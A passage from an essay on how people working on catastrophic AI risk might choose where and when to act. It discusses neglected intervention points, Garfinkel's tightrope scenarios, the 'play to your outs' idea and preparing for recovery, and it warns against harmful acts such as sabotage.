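The advice suits a whole field better than one person. A researcher who divides her week among five problems will probably master none of them. But if everyone specialises in the problem that currently looks most important, nobody will make the easy first reductions in risk elsewhere. The post argues that people underrate neglected points for this reason and because they defer to one another. One of its examples is someone trying, almost alone, to interest the French government in the risk from AGI. French policy probably matters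 less than American or Chinese policy, but the first person to work on it may still achieve more than the thousandth person working on policy in Washington.

The post concedes that this gives little help in setting priorities. It says that most plans don't help and many do harm. A planner has reason to look at a neglected point, but still has to find something useful to do there.

### A reason to look is not a licence to act

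*Every point of intervention* warns early on that attending to every point doesn't mean carrying out "every act of intervention". A planner who sees points of intervention everywhere may be tempted to use them all, including ones she could reach only by lying, threatening people or breaking things. If three minutes' thought would show her that almost everyone would consider an act really bad, she should probably not do it. If she still wants to, she should first talk to several people she trusts, and she shouldn't pick them because they will egg her on.

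The warning has practical as well as moral reasons behind it. A commenter on another post about AI risk observed that it is much easier to devise a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves a hard problem. A harmful act can also undo work at other points, an effect that is left out when the points are treated as independent events. If someone who fears AI sabotages a laboratory, officials may stop listening to everyone with similar fears, making the law, the treaty and the research programme harder to achieve.

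The three-minute test will not settle every case. The post describes a hypothetical professor whose colleagues shun him, whose students protest and who loses his government funding because he does advanced research on general AI. Its author evidently thinks this pressure is acceptable, like disapproval of someone who sells cigarettes to teenagers. Many academics would see it as an attack on a colleague for doing lawful work. Someone who expects AGI to kill everyone is in a bad position to judge such a case alone, because almost any other harm looks small by comparison.

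### Planning for the worlds where action matters

Garfinkel's talk *Catastrophic Risks From Unsafe AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes three situations people might be in. In a *bumper* scenario, things turn out well whatever anyone does, as a ball stays in a bowling lane that has bumpers. In a *waterfall* scenario, disaster follows whatever anyone does. In a *tightrope* scenario, the outcome depends on what people do. Garfinkel advises people who work on catastrophic AI risks to plan mostly as if they were in a tightrope scenario, even if that isn't very likely, because their work can't change the outcome in the other two.

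Suppose the probabilities are 50 per cent for the bumper, 30 per cent for the waterfall and 20 per cent for the tightrope. On the tightrope, people have a 40 per cent chance of success, and a proposed measure would raise it to 50 per cent. The measure would therefore raise the overall chance of a good outcome from 58 to 60 per cent. Another measure that raised the chance on the tightrope to 55 per cent at the same cost would be better, and the planner can see this without knowing how probable the tightrope is.

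To decide how much the measure is worth, the planner does need to know how likely each scenario is. Suppose a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm and the measure does 5 in every scenario. The measure prevents 10 units of harm on the tightrope but only 2 on average, which is less than it causes. Garfinkel's advice holds "all else equal", and that condition fails when a drastic measure would do harm in a world that was never in danger. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to be a normal technology, would object on this point. The planner can use the tightrope to choose among measures with similar downsides, but she should consider the full range of scenarios before asking a whole society to accept one.

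People are also poor judges of which scenario they are in. Garfinkel quotes the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who wrote in 1951 that, barring something quite unforeseeable, the century would end with human life extinct, civilisation in ruins or the world under a single government. None of these happened. He also quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who helped build the atomic bomb and after the war thought people building bridges and roads in New York were crazy, because it was all so useless. Feynman believed a catastrophe was coming, but the builders were right to continue. If a bridge costs 100 and will be worth 300 if the city survives, it is worth building as long as the city has more than a one in three chance of surviving.

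Garfinkel expects the risk from AI to rise as systems become dangerous, then fall as people learn to make them safe, defend against them and restrict their use. The total risk depends on how high it rises and how long it lasts. A risk of 2 per cent a year adds up to about 18 per cent over ten years. Halving either the yearly risk or the number of years cuts the total to just under 10 per cent. Imperfect measures can therefore help even if none would be enough alone. Garfinkel's examples include safety standards that nobody enforces and tests that are only moderately reliable. A planner who looks only for one decisive act at the last feasible point would miss these measures.

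### Assuming what one needs to be true

Someone who plans for the worlds where their action matters can easily start assuming whatever the plan needs. Suppose a plan works only if AI progress is slow, a particular government cooperates and a new safety technique succeeds. If each has a 30 per cent chance and they are independent, the chance of all three is 2.7 per cent. The planner may have justified each assumption on the grounds that there would be no hope otherwise, without multiplying the three probabilities.

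Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thinks humanity is very likely doomed, has warned against this habit. A commenter on *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* recalls him saying that a person can make such an assumption about once before it becomes a bad idea. Yudkowsky suggests that people measure their work by humanity's log odds of survival and think of any improvement as helping it to "die with dignity". Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent roughly doubles the odds, and so does raising it from 33 to 50 per cent, so the two count equally on this scale. Measuring work this way may keep someone working when the chances look tiny, but it is a bad guide to choosing where to work, because the second improvement adds about 170 times as much to the chance of survival.

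The post supports Yudkowsky's strategy but calls the slogan depressing, and suggests an idea from card games instead. A player who is losing looks for her *outs*, the cards that could still win her the game, and plays as if one of them will come. In poker, a player who holds four hearts with one card to come may know that nine of the 46 cards she hasn't seen would complete her flush. Her chance of drawing one is about 20 per cent, and it makes sense to plan for those nine cards because she will probably lose with any other.

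Several commenters object that nobody has such a list for the real world. A planner who plays to the outs she can think of may ruin others she hasn't noticed. For example, someone who is sure that only a secret project can save the world may destroy the trust that an international agreement would need. One commenter expects that a hundred people playing to different outs would undermine each other's efforts. The author accepts much of this and replies that someone with no outs should search for some, but this leaves little of the card player's strategy.

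The post's distinction between comfortable assumptions and steps that any successful plan would need still holds. If no plan can succeed without a way to detect dangerous AI systems, working on detection is reasonable even though the other steps will probably fail. Someone who works on it hasn't assumed that those steps will succeed, and her results will be useful to whoever finds a better plan. But if her work is valuable only when three particular strangers do what she hopes, she should write that down and estimate how likely they are to do it.

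### After prevention has failed

At ten on Tuesday morning, the family can no longer reach the valve before the thaw at noon. If the neighbour is away, they should set off anyway. They will arrive at two and shut off the water after it has run for two hours. If they stay away until the weekend, it will run for days. An action taken too late to prevent the damage can still be the best way to limit it, so a planner should check whether the actions that would have prevented the damage can still help before she looks for new ones.

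Once the valve is shut, the family should rescue the irreplaceable photographs in the cellar before it mops the kitchen. In larger disasters too, people should first protect what they need for recovery and could not replace. A village that eats its seed grain in a hungry winter will have nothing to sow in spring, so it should keep the seed if it can survive on anything else. A desperate last attempt at prevention can also use up reserves needed for recovery.

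A planner can begin to prepare for a catastrophe before it becomes impossible to prevent. Suppose a catastrophe has a 60 per cent chance of happening and would do 100 units of harm. A year's work could lower either the chance to 50 per cent or the harm to 80 units. Prevention would reduce the expected harm from 60 to 50, and preparation would reduce it to 48, so preparation is slightly better, though prevention would still help. Prevention usually achieves less for the same effort as the last feasible point approaches, so the best time to switch to preparation may come well before that point. If the catastrophe is extinction, nobody will be left to benefit from the preparations, so she should keep trying to prevent it as long as there is any chance worth the effort. Since people often give up too early, she might continue a small attempt at prevention even after moving most of her effort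 elsewhere.

Preparations for surviving a collapse also have lead times. *Fireside Chat with Toby Ord (2018)* raises the idea of printing out Wikipedia, presumably so that survivors without computers could read it. This requires working printers and power stations, so the last point at which it can be done comes before the collapse, and perhaps before anyone can tell that prevention has failed.
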